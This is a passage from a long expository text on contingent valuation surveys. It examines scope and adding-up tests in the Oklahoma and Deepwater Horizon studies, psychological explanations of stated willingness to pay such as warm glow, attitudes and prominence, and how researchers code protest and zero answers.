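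The third, a 2009 damage assessment for the Illinois River system and Tenkiller Lake in Oklahoma, had passed the standard scope test. The survey asked people whether they would pay for alum treatments to undo the effects of poultry litter spread on nearby land. In the main version, the treatments would return the river to its condition in about 1960 in 10 years rather than 50, and the lake in 20 years rather than 60. In the smaller version, the river would recover in 10 years without treatment, and alum would shorten the lake's recovery from 60 years to 50.

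Desvousges and colleagues treated the difference between the two values as the implied value of everything the main version added, and found it too small to be explained by diminishing returns or substitution. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who had run the Oklahoma survey, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that this misread their scenarios and that their study belongs with the majority that cannot be judged. They have a point about the method, because an adding-up test needs three values and two versions supply only two. Desvousges and colleagues calculated the third by subtraction when they could have asked people for it.

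In 2015 the same critics did ask. They put the Oklahoma questionnaire online and split the main programme into four successive steps, each valued by a separate group. The first step sped up the river's recovery and the other three sped up the lake's. Whitehead reproduces the results:

| What the group valued | Mean WTP (lower bound) |
|---|---|
| Whole programme | $200 |
| First step | $187 |
| Second step | $97 |
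| Third step | $144 |
| Fourth step | $181 |
| Sum of the four steps | about $610 |

The values of the parts added up to three times the value of the whole programme. Respondents valued the last step, which only made the lake recover sooner, almost as highly as the entire programme for the river and lake.

In *A Comment on “An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations”*, Whitehead (2017) objects that this was not an adding-up test, because nobody told the later groups that they had already paid for the earlier steps. He argues that the values of parts valued independently should add up to more than the value of the whole, so consistent respondents would produce this result. But the questionnaire he quotes weakens this objection. It told people who valued the second step that the river would recover in 10 years anyway, so their starting point already included the first improvement and lacked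 only the payment for it. For the figures to be consistent, paying $187 for the river and smaller sums for the early lake steps would have to cut the value of the last three steps from $422 to $13, or by 97 per cent. Whitehead suggests that households may have a small budget for the environment, which could explain some of this fall, but hardly all of it.

Whitehead's criticism of the data is stronger. Only 980 people from an opt-in online panel answered, or about 33 for each combination of the five versions and six costs. In the version for the whole programme, support rose from 61 per cent at a cost of $45 to 69 per cent at $80. Whitehead also turned the votes into values by three other methods. The whole was worth $250 and the parts together $418 by the first, $434 and $1,114 by the second, and $201 and $359 by the third, which uses medians. Only the second difference was statistically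 significant.

Desvousges and colleagues answered with a list of 12 mistakes. They pointed out, correctly, that medians need not add up even when every person is consistent, and that the first method implies that many people would pay a negative sum. In *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024), Whitehead conceded one mistake, inferring from overlapping confidence intervals that two values did not differ. He then recalculated the interval for the whole programme by the second method and got $234 to $2,062, which includes the $1,114 for the parts.

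The interval is too wide to either rule out adding up or support it. In all four calculations, the parts are together worth 67 to 205 per cent more than the whole. The experiment is too small to settle much about careful face-to-face surveys, but its results still favour the critics.

Whitehead also explains why counts of studies that pass are not very reliable. Desvousges and colleagues had classed a little over a third of scope studies as passing the standard test, including one of Whitehead's own. That study's original manuscript showed that the result held under some statistical assumptions but not others. A referee called this analysis "nonsense", the editor agreed, and the journal printed a single version that passed. Another of Whitehead's papers did report such checks, and Desvousges and colleagues classed it as mixed.

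### The Deepwater Horizon survey

By then the argument concerned a live case, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. BP's well released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, the largest marine spill in American history. According to Whitehead, BP funded Desvousges, Mathews and Train, and paid for all but one chapter of a 2017 book that reprinted their Oklahoma test and argued against contingent valuation. Whitehead had worked on the other side, as a consultant on Florida's damage claim.

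The public officials responsible for the Gulf's natural resources commissioned a national CV survey under NOAA's guidance. The team included Carson and Kevin Boyle, who had previously worked on Exxon's side. After more than three years of preparation, interviewers questioned 3,656 adults in person between October 2013 and July 2014. The response rate was 48 per cent. Interviewers told respondents that another spill would happen within 15 years, and asked them to vote on a programme that would prevent its damage for a one-time tax of $15, $65, $135, $265 or $435.

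Half of the respondents read about a smaller set of injuries: oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The others read about these and harm to bottlenose dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. Support for the programme fell as the tax rose, but at every tax level it was 2 to 6 percentage points higher with the larger set. The lower bound on mean WTP was $136 for the smaller set and $153 for the larger. Over 112.6 million households, the larger figure comes to $17.2 billion, and the smaller would come to $15.3 billion.

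The survey team therefore concluded that the votes passed both tests that economic theory requires of a single yes/no question. In their view, theory does not determine how much the extra animals should add, so $17 is what Americans think those animals are worth after everything else.

On Diamond's reasoning, the $17 gap implies that a group asked only about dolphins, corals, snails, young fish and turtles should offer no more than about $17. Both versions of the survey offer to prevent all the damage they describe, so they vary the size of the problem. If dolphins and turtles are even partly substitutes for birds and marshes, preventing both sets of harm should be worth at least as much as the two valued separately. The Oklahoma figures suggest that the group would offer far more than $17, but the survey had only two versions, so it could not test this. The $17 is also a rough estimate,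 because both values are lower bounds, the margin of error on the gap is about $18 either way, and people who read about the smaller set may have assumed that dolphins would suffer too.

The disagreement matters a great deal for deciding what a polluter owes. If harm to five more kinds of wildlife adds only an eighth to the bill, a company that causes a much smaller spill could owe nearly as much. It matters less for deciding whether to prevent another such spill, since even the smaller set of injuries justifies spending $15.3 billion on prevention.

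BP settled in April 2016 for $20.8 billion. Of this, $8.8 billion was for natural resources, which is about half the survey's total. The reasoning behind the settlement is confidential.

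## What a stated amount expresses: preference, attitude or moral satisfaction

While lawyers and economists argued over how much money survey answers could justify, psychologists asked what people are doing when they name a sum. A shopper who says she would pay $80 a year to keep ducks out of oil ponds, and seems not to mind how many ducks, may be paying for a good feeling or showing how much dying birds upset her. She may instead have a real preference about something the interviewer did not mean to ask about. Whether a government can use the $80 figure depends on which of these explains her answer.

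### Moral satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch thought their respondents in Vancouver were buying moral satisfaction, the feeling of having done something for a good cause. Helping a small cause can feel about as good as helping a large one, so WTP should depend on how satisfying a cause is to support and hardly at all on how much the programme delivers. To test this, they asked people how much satisfaction they would get from contributing to various causes. *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (Kahneman and Ritov, 1994) recounts that the causes rated most satisfying also tended to attract the highest WTP.

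Nickerson found a flaw in this inference. The hypothesis is about individuals, but the test compared averages across causes, and average satisfaction can rise with average WTP even when the two are unrelated for most individuals. Suppose nine people in ten would pay $10 for any cause, and the tenth would pay $200 for clean beaches and $20 for a library. The average is $29 for beaches and $11 for the library. If people also rate beaches as more satisfying to support, average satisfaction and average WTP rank the two causes in the same order, although satisfaction makes no difference to what nine of the ten would pay.

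Even a correlation within each person between stated amounts and satisfaction from contributing would not show that the amounts express moral satisfaction. Someone who values clean beaches will be pleased to help clean them, so ordinary preferences predict the same correlation.

### Warm glow and free good feelings

Economists know a similar idea as warm glow, satisfaction from the act of giving, apart from what the gift achieves. James Andreoni built it into a model of charity in 1989. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, uses the model to separate two reasons for donating to protect grizzly bears. Let G be what everyone else gives and g one person's own gift, and let v(y, total | own gift) be the well-being she can reach on an income of y. Then

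v(y − A, G + g | 0) = v(y, G | 0)

v(y − W, G | g) = v(y, G | 0)

In the first line, a stranger makes the gift in her place, so the bears benefit but she gives nothing. A is what the extra protection is worth to her. In the second line, she gives but another donor withdraws the same amount, so the bears gain nothing. W is what the warm glow of giving is worth to her.

Bishop concludes that warm glow would make surveys fail scope tests only if many respondents were pure egoists, for whom A is zero, because anyone else should pay more for more bears. He is right about the direction, but the increase can be too small for a survey to detect. Suppose the glow is worth $50, and the bears are worth $2 under a small programme and $4 under one twice as large. WTP rises from $52 to $54, a scope elasticity of 0.05. If the answers have a standard deviation of $100, a survey would need about 40,000 people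 in each group to have a good chance of detecting the rise.

Nunes and Schokkaert (2001), in *Warm Glow and Embedding in Contingent Valuation*, estimated how strongly warm glow motivated each respondent and removed its effect from the stated amounts. They based the estimates on questions about attitudes, using factor analysis, which reduces many related answers to a few underlying scores. The unadjusted amounts failed the scope test, but the adjusted "dry" values passed both the scope test and the adding-up test.

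Removing a fixed warm glow would help values add up. If each half of a park is worth $10 to a visitor and supporting any programme gives her a $20 glow, she will pay $30 for either half but only $40 for the whole. Without the glow, she will pay $20 for the whole, which is the sum of its halves. The scope result is harder to explain. If two random groups feel the same average glow, subtracting it lowers both averages equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The improvement must then come from less scatter in the answers or from chance differences in glow between the groups. Attitude questions may also measure a general enthusiasm for nature. The study makes it plausible that warm glow contributes to the anomalies, but not that it is the main cause.

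Bishop also argues that surveys should count warm glow, because it is a real benefit to the giver. The federal panel on CV had wanted surveys to deflect it. His argument works for a programme that donations will pay for, but he adds that the payment method in the survey should match the real one, since people may enjoy donating more than paying tax. The only experiment he knows of on this found that paying taxes gave people no warm glow, positive or negative. The argument is harder to apply to damage claims, because an oil spill that deprives people of birds does not take away the pleasure of giving.

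Bishop thinks many critics of CV who cite Andreoni have a different idea in mind, which he calls the good feelings hypothesis. On this hypothesis, respondents can enjoy feeling generous without paying, because nobody collects the money. Bishop replies that this cannot explain why respondents limit the amounts they state. People in Vancouver who had offered $136 for environmental services could have enjoyed feeling more generous by naming another large sum for rescue equipment, yet they allocated only $14 of the total to it. He also cites a vaccination survey by Shiell and Gold, in which embedding persisted although the vaccinations benefited only the people who received them. Embedding can therefore occur without good feelings about a worthy cause, though such feelings could still make it worse for public goods.

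### Attitudes on a dollar scale

Kahneman later put less weight on the pleasure of giving. He and his colleagues argue that a stated sum expresses an attitude, a tendency to view something with favour or disfavour, and that the core of an attitude is a quick emotional reaction. People can express the same attitude by smiling, voting, ticking a box or naming a sum. If stated sums do express attitudes, answers to different questions about the same goods should rank them in nearly the same order.

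Kahneman and Ritov tested this in the summer of 1991 with 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. Each visitor read between 9 and 19 headlines from a set covering 37 public issues, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Some visitors stated how much they would give to a proposed solution through a voluntary entry on their tax form. Others rated their support for government action, the satisfaction they would get from contributing (for 19 of the problems), or the importance of the problem. Those who rated importance read nothing about a solution. The rank correlations between the average answers were high:

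| | WTP | Support | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 0.84 | | |
| Importance of the problem | 0.76 | 0.84 | |
| Satisfaction from contributing | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, but the reliability of each measure was only 0.85 to 0.90, so the measures agreed almost as closely as their reliability allowed. Kahneman and colleagues also checked Nickerson's concern that a few unusual people had produced the agreement, and were satisfied that they had not.

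But people with ordinary preferences would also produce high correlations, because they will pay more to solve problems they consider important. A one-sentence headline also gives readers little to react to except the topic. Kahneman and Ritov accept that their method is not CV, and they call the flaws it suggests in full surveys "not proven", after the Scottish verdict. A later study gave 190 people five surveys of realistic length, in two two-hour sessions, and found correlations between 0.67 and 1. However, high correlations can easily arise by chance when there are only five goods to rank.

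The spread of the dollar answers is better evidence for the attitude account. Differences between the issues explained only 4 per cent of the variation in WTP, compared with 8 to 16 per cent for the ratings. When the researchers replaced each person's dollar amounts with ranks, the figure rose to 23 per cent, close to the 26 to 28 per cent for ranked ratings. People apparently agreed fairly well about which issues mattered more but used very different dollar scales.

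Something similar happens in laboratories when people assign numbers to the loudness of tones without a standard tone for comparison. One person may call a tone 10 and another may call it 500, but nobody concludes that the second hears it 50 times as loud. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that much of the difference between a $10 answer and a $500 answer is equally arbitrary. Economists can reply that answers should differ because people differ in income and taste. Kahneman and colleagues say that such characteristics usually predict the answers poorly or not at all, although income has at least some effect in most CV studies.

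They found the same patterns in punitive damages, where nobody is buying anything. In an experiment with 114 people eligible for jury service, people who judged only one case awarded a median of $2 million if it was a child's injury from a faulty safety cap and $5 million if it was a business fraud. Among people who judged both cases, 75 per cent awarded more for the injury, and the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud. Substitution between goods and limited household income cannot explain this reversal, because jurors spend none of their own money, but it is easy to explain if the awards express an attitude that depends on what else comes to mind.

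### One bird standing for all

Attitude theory explains scope insensitivity through valuation by prototype. A respondent who reads about birds dying in oil ponds probably pictures one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. Her feeling about that picture determines the sum she names. The picture is the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds die, so she neglects the number unless something draws her attention to it.

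Kahneman and colleagues point to the same neglect of set size in how people remember pain. People judge a past painful experience by a typical moment and largely ignore how long it lasted. Adding a final stretch of milder pain can even make the episode seem less bad, although it contains more pain. The parallel makes the survey results less surprising, but it does not prove that respondents to any particular survey relied on a mental picture.

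A list of different kinds of goods has no single prototype, and there is some evidence that people judge such a list by its most valued item. This could explain why adding eagles and falcons raised WTP in the survey on DDT off Southern California. An informal replication by Jonathan Levav, using ratings of importance, generally supported this explanation.

When a survey makes quantity prominent, people do take it into account, but apparently by adding to their answer. Suppose a person cares four times as much about each dolphin as about each lizard, and the two populations are equally large. Preventing the loss of a further tenth of the dolphins should then be worth four times as much to her as preventing the same loss of lizards. Kahneman and Ritov, in unpublished research, told people how far the population of a species had fallen and asked how much of a $40 contribution they would divert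 to restoring it. A steeper fall raised the sum by almost the same number of dollars for popular and unpopular species. The answers followed

stated sum = amount for the species + amount for the size of the decline

whereas a consistent valuation would, roughly, multiply the two. The $40 limit may have held down the sums for the best-loved animals. Still, additive answers would explain why surveys so easily pass internal scope tests.

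### Coral reefs and bone-marrow cancer

If attitudes depend on the comparisons that come to mind, introducing another good should be able to change them. Kahneman and colleagues asked people about damage to coral reefs from cyanide fishing in Asia and about a rise in multiple myeloma, a bone-marrow cancer, among the elderly. They expected people to see the reefs as an important ecological problem and myeloma as a minor health problem, but to put health before ecology once they thought about both. Each person judged one problem, then judged the other with both in mind.

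| | Coral reefs first | Myeloma first | Coral reefs second | Myeloma second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (0–6), San Francisco | 3.78 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 4.26 |
| Satisfaction (0–6), San Francisco | 3.54 | 2.84 | 3.24 | 4.18 |
| Satisfaction (0–6), Austin | 3.47 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 3.76 |
| WTP, Austin | $45 | $69 | $59 | $109 |

On all three ratings, the reefs rated higher when people judged a problem alone, and myeloma rated higher when they judged it second. Language partly explains this, since "important" can mean important for an environmental problem, just as a big eagle is smaller than a small car. Dollars have no such flexible meaning, so the dollar row matters most. People would pay more for myeloma in both positions, but the gap grew from $24 to $50 (p < 0.001), which is hard to reconcile with a settled value for each good.

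Kahneman and Ritov found a reversal when they compared contributions with choices for seven pairs of problems, each with one ecological problem and one health problem. Among people who stated different sums for the two problems in a pair, an average of 41 per cent would give more for the health problem. When other people had to choose which of the two programmes to keep, 66 per cent of responses favoured health. In five pairs of problems from the same category, contributions and choices largely agreed.

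A consistent person could still answer both questions this way. She might donate to a reef because she expects the government to look after public health anyway, but keep the health programme if only one of the two could survive. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence against stable preferences than the widening gap in dollars, which appeared even though the type of question stayed the same.

### Numbers that are hard to judge

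The psychologist Christopher Hsee offers an explanation for neglect of quantity that relies less on emotion. He suggests that people ignore a number when they have nothing to compare it with. In one of his experiments, people set salaries for two computer programmers. One had completed 70 projects and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had completed 10 projects and had an average of 4.9. Few people know whether 10 projects is a lot, but a grade with a known maximum is easy to interpret. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated the experiment as one of seven replications with 896 Americans. As in the original, experience counted for more when people saw the candidates side by side than when they saw them separately.

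If this is why external scope tests fail, people should respond more to a number that is obviously large or small on its own. Kahneman and colleagues suggest this is why WTP to reduce the risk from chlorinated water rose fourfold, since anyone can see that a risk with a string of zeros after the decimal point is tiny. People should also be more sensitive to the amount of a good when the good is familiar. *Frozen by stress*, a 2019 paper on scope insensitivity, cites research in which people were more sensitive to the duration of familiar stimuli.

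Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich brought feeling back into the explanation in *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004). They distinguish valuation by calculation, in which value rises fairly steadily with quantity, from valuation by feeling, in which it is close to a step:

value = 0 if there is none of the good, and roughly constant for any amount above that

In one experiment, people offered similar donations to save one endangered panda or four when the presentation was emotionally rich, but were more sensitive to the number when it was plainer. In another, the monetary value of what people would receive affected the appeal of music books less than that of cash.

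FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* lists one replication of this work, by Feldman and Tam in 2021, and classes the outcome as mixed. In the music-book experiment, they again found that feeling reduced sensitivity to value, but the effect explained about 1 per cent of the variation in answers, compared with 2 per cent in the original. Feeling probably does reduce sensitivity to scope, but an effect this small is a weak basis for explaining why a hundredfold increase in the number of birds made almost no difference.

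Difficulty in judging numbers cannot be the whole explanation either. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of 12 projects to prevent flood deaths. On average they gave £13,175 to save one British life and about £14,900 to save five (£2,972 per life), although each participant saw both projects and would have known that five is more than one. The instructions warned them not to spend unnecessarily, so some may have guessed at what flood defences cost instead of valuing the lives.

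The same people later read headlines in a brain scanner about lives at risk, mixed with notices about lottery credits they might lose. Responses in some brain areas rose with the number of credits but fell as the number of British lives rose. For foreign lives, the responses were strongest at moderate numbers. The participants had allocated more money to save more lives, so the brain responses cannot by themselves have determined the sums, even though the pattern looks like valuation by feeling.

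### The type of good and its quantity

Baron and Greene think people judge how important a type of good is, regardless of quantity, and pick a sum to match. They called this hypothesis prominence. Most people will say confidently that life is more important than money, but feel tricked if someone then asks whether they would spend $100,000 to extend a stranger's life by an hour. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, explains how he and Greene designed experiments to distinguish prominence from rival hypotheses.

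In one experiment, people stated their WTP for a car safety device per death prevented, rather than for the whole device. The sum per death was about the same whether the device would prevent one or ten deaths per million drivers, and it was similar to what people offered for a whole device. For example, a driver might offer $50 for each of ten deaths prevented, which values the device at $500, but offer only about $50 when asked about the whole device. Warm glow or a limited budget would lead her to offer less per death when there are more deaths to pay for. Some people may have misread the question, but this would also suggest that they were responding to the topic.

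In another experiment, Baron and Greene tested whether people treat the question as a request for a contribution, in which case the size of the whole programme would hardly matter to them. They told respondents that the size was fixed and that the programme would go ahead only if more than half of respondents were willing to pay their share of the cost. This did not make the answers more sensitive to quantity. To test whether limited budgets explained the insensitivity, they asked about willingness to accept (WTA), which a person's budget does not limit. WTA for two goods was less than twice WTA for one, although losing the second of two similar goods should hurt more than losing the first.

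People were more sensitive to quantity when it was harder to ignore. When they chose the size of a cut in a government programme from a given range, their WTP to prevent it varied more with the size than when the question stated it. Reminding people of other goods brought the value of parts bought together closer to the sum of their separate values. People who first saw the full context of a medical insurance package valued two of its parts at $163 together and a total of $165 separately. Without the context, the figures were $155 and $180. Forgetting about alternatives may therefore explain some embedding, but it cannot explain why people ignore a quantity stated in the question.

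Baron describes other studies in which people gave the same answer to questions that should have had different answers. In New Zealand, Simon Kemp and K. Willetts asked people to rate government services, whose costs ranged from NZ$8 million for the national symphony orchestra to NZ$4,314 million for retirement income. One group rated the total value of each service and another rated its value per dollar. Both sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the logarithm of cost. In a 1979 study, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked how serious various causes of death were, as a multiple of either $10,000 or $1,000,000. The multiples did not depend on the unit, so the implied sums differed by a factor of 100.

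### A real preference about something else

A person with consistent preferences may also state much the same amount whatever the quantity, if they are valuing something other than the good in the survey. The most direct evidence is Schkade and Payne's think-aloud study, *How people respond to contingent valuation questions*, which recorded what people considered as they answered the questionnaire on birds in oil ponds. Some felt obliged to pay a fair share of the cost of the solution. Others used their answer to signal concern about a wider set of environmental issues.

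Both kinds of reasoning make the number of birds nearly irrelevant. A person paying for nature in general, for example, may treat ducks as a symbol of it. Her $80 may then be a real value, but it would be a mistake to count it as the value of ducks, or to add it to another $80 she offered for fish. Think-aloud reports are limited because people can mention only the reasons they notice, and talking may prompt them to find respectable ones.

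People can also fail a scope test because they do not believe in the larger programme, or because they prefer less. In Bishop's example from northern Wisconsin, which had about 200 wolves, residents would pay more to raise the population to 300 than to 800. Further questions showed that many feared for their pets, their livestock and the deer. Their preference was sensible, but under a scope test alone it would have counted as a failure.

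### Juice, pens and restaurant meals

Similar anomalies occur when people buy ordinary goods with their own money, so better surveys may not remove them. Bishop describes two laboratory experiments that used a method designed to encourage honest answers. The buyer states the most she would pay, the experimenter draws a price at random, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her stated maximum. Overstating her maximum risks a bad purchase, and understating it risks missing a bargain.

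In 1997 Bateman and colleagues sold vouchers for a main course and a dessert at a local restaurant. In three of their four tests, the separate values of the two vouchers did not add up to the value of the pair. In 2008 Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen sold packs of orange juice, alone or in bundles with pens, correction tape and a disposable camera. People who priced the juice first offered an average of 2.40 Canadian dollars for it, while those who priced it after the larger bundles offered 1.67. The effect disappeared when the goods would go to charity instead, which is the opposite of what one would expect if good feelings about giving caused it.

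These results make it hard to blame the anomalies entirely on hypothetical questions or on the pleasure of supporting good causes. But the effect was smaller for juice, which lost about 30 per cent of its value, than for rescue equipment in Vancouver, which lost almost 90 per cent, or the Alaskan programme, which lost over 99 per cent. The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, though we would expect this pattern if experience with a good limits how much its value can change. The consequences also differ, because a shopper who is inconsistent about juice may overpay by 73 cents, while a government may have no other evidence of what a remote coast is worth.

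### Which explanations the evidence separates

Baron and Greene's experiments count heavily against limited budgets and confusion with charity as general explanations. Their case against warm glow is less secure. Baron argues against it on the grounds that ratings of importance, which involve no giving, are also insensitive to quantity. But a rating scale has a maximum, so someone who rates the loss of 2,000 birds at 4 out of 6 can't rate the loss of 200,000 a hundred times higher. The experiment on WTP per death prevented is better evidence, because dollar amounts have no such limit.

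No test has yet clearly separated prominence theory from attitude theory. In both, people respond to the type of good and overlook its quantity unless something draws attention to the quantity. The response is a feeling in attitude theory and a cooler judgment of importance in prominence theory. Measuring importance cannot settle which is right, because Kahneman and colleagues treat ratings of importance as expressions of feeling. A better test would vary how emotionally a survey presents a good while keeping its importance the same. The panda experiment comes closest to this, and its results suggest that feeling plays some role.

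Disbelief explains only part of the insensitivity to scope. In the Lofoten oil-spill survey, adjusting for it raised the scope elasticity only from 0.12 to 0.19. It is harder to test whether people were valuing nature in general, because a person who pays for ducks as a symbol of nature is also expressing an attitude to nature.

Whether answers express a misdirected preference or an attitude affects how officials can use them. If respondents misunderstood or disbelieved the survey, a clearer and more credible one could still measure what the good is worth to them. If they were expressing an attitude, the answers are better suited to ranking problems than to setting a budget, and even the ranking can change when people think about another kind of problem, as it did for coral reefs and myeloma.

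## Protest answers, "don't know" and how surveys count them

In the survey on birds in oil ponds, a quarter of the 1,205 shoppers either named no sum or wrote $0 for reasons that the researchers treated as objections. Researchers must decide how to count these people before calculating an average. Here, that decision can change average willingness to pay (WTP) by $21, more than twice the difference between average WTP to save 2,000 birds and average WTP to save 200,000.

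### Why people write zero

People who give protest answers reject the question or its terms. A shopper who thinks oil companies should pay to cover their own ponds may write $0, even though she would give $30 to save the ducks in some other way. A true zero comes from someone who accepts the question but would give nothing, either because he does not care about ducks or because he has no money to spare. For someone who has tried to think of a figure and can't, the honest answer is "don't know". People who answer strategically have a figure in mind but state a different one to influence the outcome. Such a person might write $0 in the hope that others will pay, or $1,000 because he does not expect to be charged for it.

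Since all four people might write $0, researchers ask respondents to explain themselves. In the bird survey, everyone who had not written a positive sum chose their most important reason from a list. Desvousges and colleagues sorted the reasons as follows:

| Reason | Counted as |
|---|---|
| My household can't afford to pay | True zero |
| Protecting the birds is worth nothing to my household | True zero |
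| We would choose to spend the money in other ways | True zero |
| My household should not have to pay | Protest |
| Higher prices are not a good way to pay | Protest |
| Wire-net covers would not be effective | Protest |
| There wasn't enough information | Protest |
| I could not determine a dollar amount | Protest |

Respondents could also write in their own reason. The team counted it as a protest if, for example, the respondent said the government should find the money in its existing budget.

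Some of these decisions depend on what the survey is for. A shopper who thinks the netting won't work has a good reason to pay nothing for it, however much she cares about ducks. Her zero is accurate for an official who wants to know whether people would support the netting, but useless for a court that wants to know what the ducks are worth.

The last reason in the table, being unable to determine a dollar amount, is the hardest to defend as a protest. Desvousges and colleagues describe protesters as people who place some value on the good but reject the way the survey measures it. A shopper who cannot name an amount has not necessarily rejected the method. She may feel that the ducks are worth somewhere between $5 and $100 to her, or she may have no idea. She is protesting only if her answer is a polite refusal to put a price on wildlife. Most shoppers in Georgia had probably never thought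 about ducks in Texan oil ponds, so on Fischhoff's view of basic values, many of them should have been unable to name a figure.

Counting these people as protesters also hides evidence. Critics of contingent valuation (CV) say that people have no dollar value for unfamiliar goods, but this practice removes respondents who report exactly that and keeps only those who gave a number. Exxon's team had no reason to protect the method, so it was probably following common practice when it did this.

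Other surveys separate true zeros from protests in equally debatable ways. *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia* reports that 353 of 645 people surveyed did not want to contribute to a fund for threatened birds. The researchers counted the 32 per cent of refusers who already gave to another cause as true zeros, and the 11 per cent who would not give to any fund of this kind as protesters. But people in the first group may still care a good deal about birds, and those in the second may not care about them at all.

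Researchers usually ask people to explain their answer only if they offer nothing. The bird survey team also asked people who offered money. One reason they could choose was that they had offered more than their household would really agree to pay, to make sure the birds were protected. Anyone who chose this reason was openly admitting to a strategic answer, but the team excluded no positive sum because of the reason given. It did remove 49 very large sums under other rules.

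### How common protests are

Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, put the share of protesters at about 20 per cent across many studies. In their own survey of 1,335 people on farm animal welfare, they asked everyone to explain their answers, including those who had offered money. They classed 32 per cent of respondents as protesters, but only 8 per cent of respondents had both protested and offered nothing. Asking only the people who offered nothing would therefore have missed three quarters of the protesters. True zeros, which they define as answers from people satisfied with things as they were, were rare (0.4 per cent).

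Frey and Pirscher also found that many protesters had moral reasons, and that protesters had neither misunderstood the question nor refused to answer it. This counts against the idea that protesters are mostly careless or confused. However, farm animals may attract more moral objections than most goods in CV surveys, so the result may not apply to a visitor fee for a beach, for example.

Rates vary enormously between surveys. Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff (2010), in *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys*, combined the data from ten surveys with 22,049 respondents. On average 13.7 per cent of respondents protested, but the average conceals a wide range:

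| What people valued | Type of question | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Safer chicken fillets | Choice experiment | 3.1% |
| The look of forests | Choice experiment | 6.9% |
| A restored stream in Copenhagen | Choice experiment | 11.8% |
| Wetlands along the River Elbe | CV, payment card | 19.6% |
| A restored marsh on a Danish island | CV, yes/no vote | 34.4% |
| Flood protection in Jutland | CV, open-ended | 39.9% |
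| The Wadden Sea coast as sea levels rise | CV, payment card | 55.7% |

With other factors held constant, people were 12 percentage points less likely to protest in a choice experiment than in a CV survey, and 12 points less likely when they could buy the good in a market. They were 4 points more likely to protest when the question was open-ended. People who knew more about the good were 4 points less likely to protest, while older people, poorer people and parents were more likely to.

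The effect of choice experiments may come partly from how protesters are identified. Researchers normally look for them only among people who never offer to pay. In a choice experiment, those are the people who choose "no change" on every card, so anyone who chooses another option even once is not checked. The same may be true of the effect of knowledge. Some of the ten surveys counted "don't know" as a protest and others did not. In surveys that count it, people who know little will appear to protest more even if they object to nothing. Ten surveys are also too few to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. For instance, both surveys on chicken were choice experiments about a market good.

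Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, used a broader set of 254 samples from 157 studies, but could compare only surveys, not individual respondents. More people protested when the payment was an entrance fee. This is compatible with Mørkbak and colleagues' finding that a tax reduces protests by about 7 points, though they suggest the effect may be local, because people in the countries they studied are used to paying for new policies through taxes. Many other survey features had no significant effect in Meyerhoff and Liebe's data. They also found that most studies do not adequately report how they identified protesters or handled their answers, so readers often cannot tell whether a protest rate is low because few respondents objected or because the study defined protest narrowly.

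### What the coding does to the average

Suppose a share p of respondents protest. The average for the whole sample is then

average WTP = (1 − p) × average of those who answered + p × average of those who protested

The difficulty is that nobody has observed the last term. Every way of handling protesters amounts to an assumption about it.

Researchers usually drop protest answers. The remaining average describes the whole population only if protesters would, on average, have offered the same as everyone else. Counting protest answers as zeros assumes that the good is worth nothing to protesters, which is implausible for someone who thinks that the polluter should pay. A third approach is to estimate what protesters would have offered. The simplest model assumes that a protester values the good as much as a non-protester of the same age, income and attitudes. More elaborate models allow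 for unmeasured traits that affect both protesting and WTP, but their results depend on statistical assumptions that are hard to check against the data, since no protester in the sample has revealed a value.

The bird survey shows how much is at stake. Its 855 usable answers include 146 true zeros. The team excluded another 95 zeros as protests, 206 people who gave no number, and the 49 very large sums. Leaving those large sums out throughout, the averages are:

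| Treatment | People counted | Average WTP |
|---|---|---|
| Drop protest zeros and people who gave no number | 855 | $82 |
| Count protest zeros as $0, drop people who gave no number | 950 | $74 |
| Count both groups as $0 | 1,156 | $61 |

If a model predicted that the 301 people in the two groups would have offered half as much as the others, the average would be $71. Across 100 million households, the gap between the top and bottom rows is about $2.1 billion a year. No test on these data can show which row is right.

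However, the coding does not explain why WTP barely varied with the number of birds. The team excluded 28 per cent of people from the 2,000-bird version and 30 per cent from each of the two versions with larger numbers. Counting all of them as zeros, including those who named very large sums, would have given averages of $58, $55 and $62. How a survey codes people who reject or cannot answer the question can change the level of WTP a great deal without changing how it varies with the number of birds.

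Dropping protesters can change average WTP much more than it did in the bird survey. Thomas Stevens and his colleagues, cited by Desvousges and colleagues, kept protesters in their survey of four wildlife species in New England and noted that removing them would have raised WTP by 40 per cent. With a protest rate of 55.7 per cent, as in the Wadden Sea survey, dropping protesters makes average WTP more than twice as high as counting them as zeros.

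Dropping protesters also changes whom the survey represents. If older and poorer people protest more, the remaining sample is younger and richer than the population, and richer people generally offer more. Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014) warn of this selection bias in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys*, which expands the earlier work to 38 surveys. They add that it makes values from different surveys hard to compare. In a good survey, three quarters of the people approached might take part. If the researchers then exclude 29 per cent of them, as in the bird survey, only about 53 per cent of the intended sample is left. Arrow and colleagues, on the federal panel on CV, feared that those who remained might be "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts".

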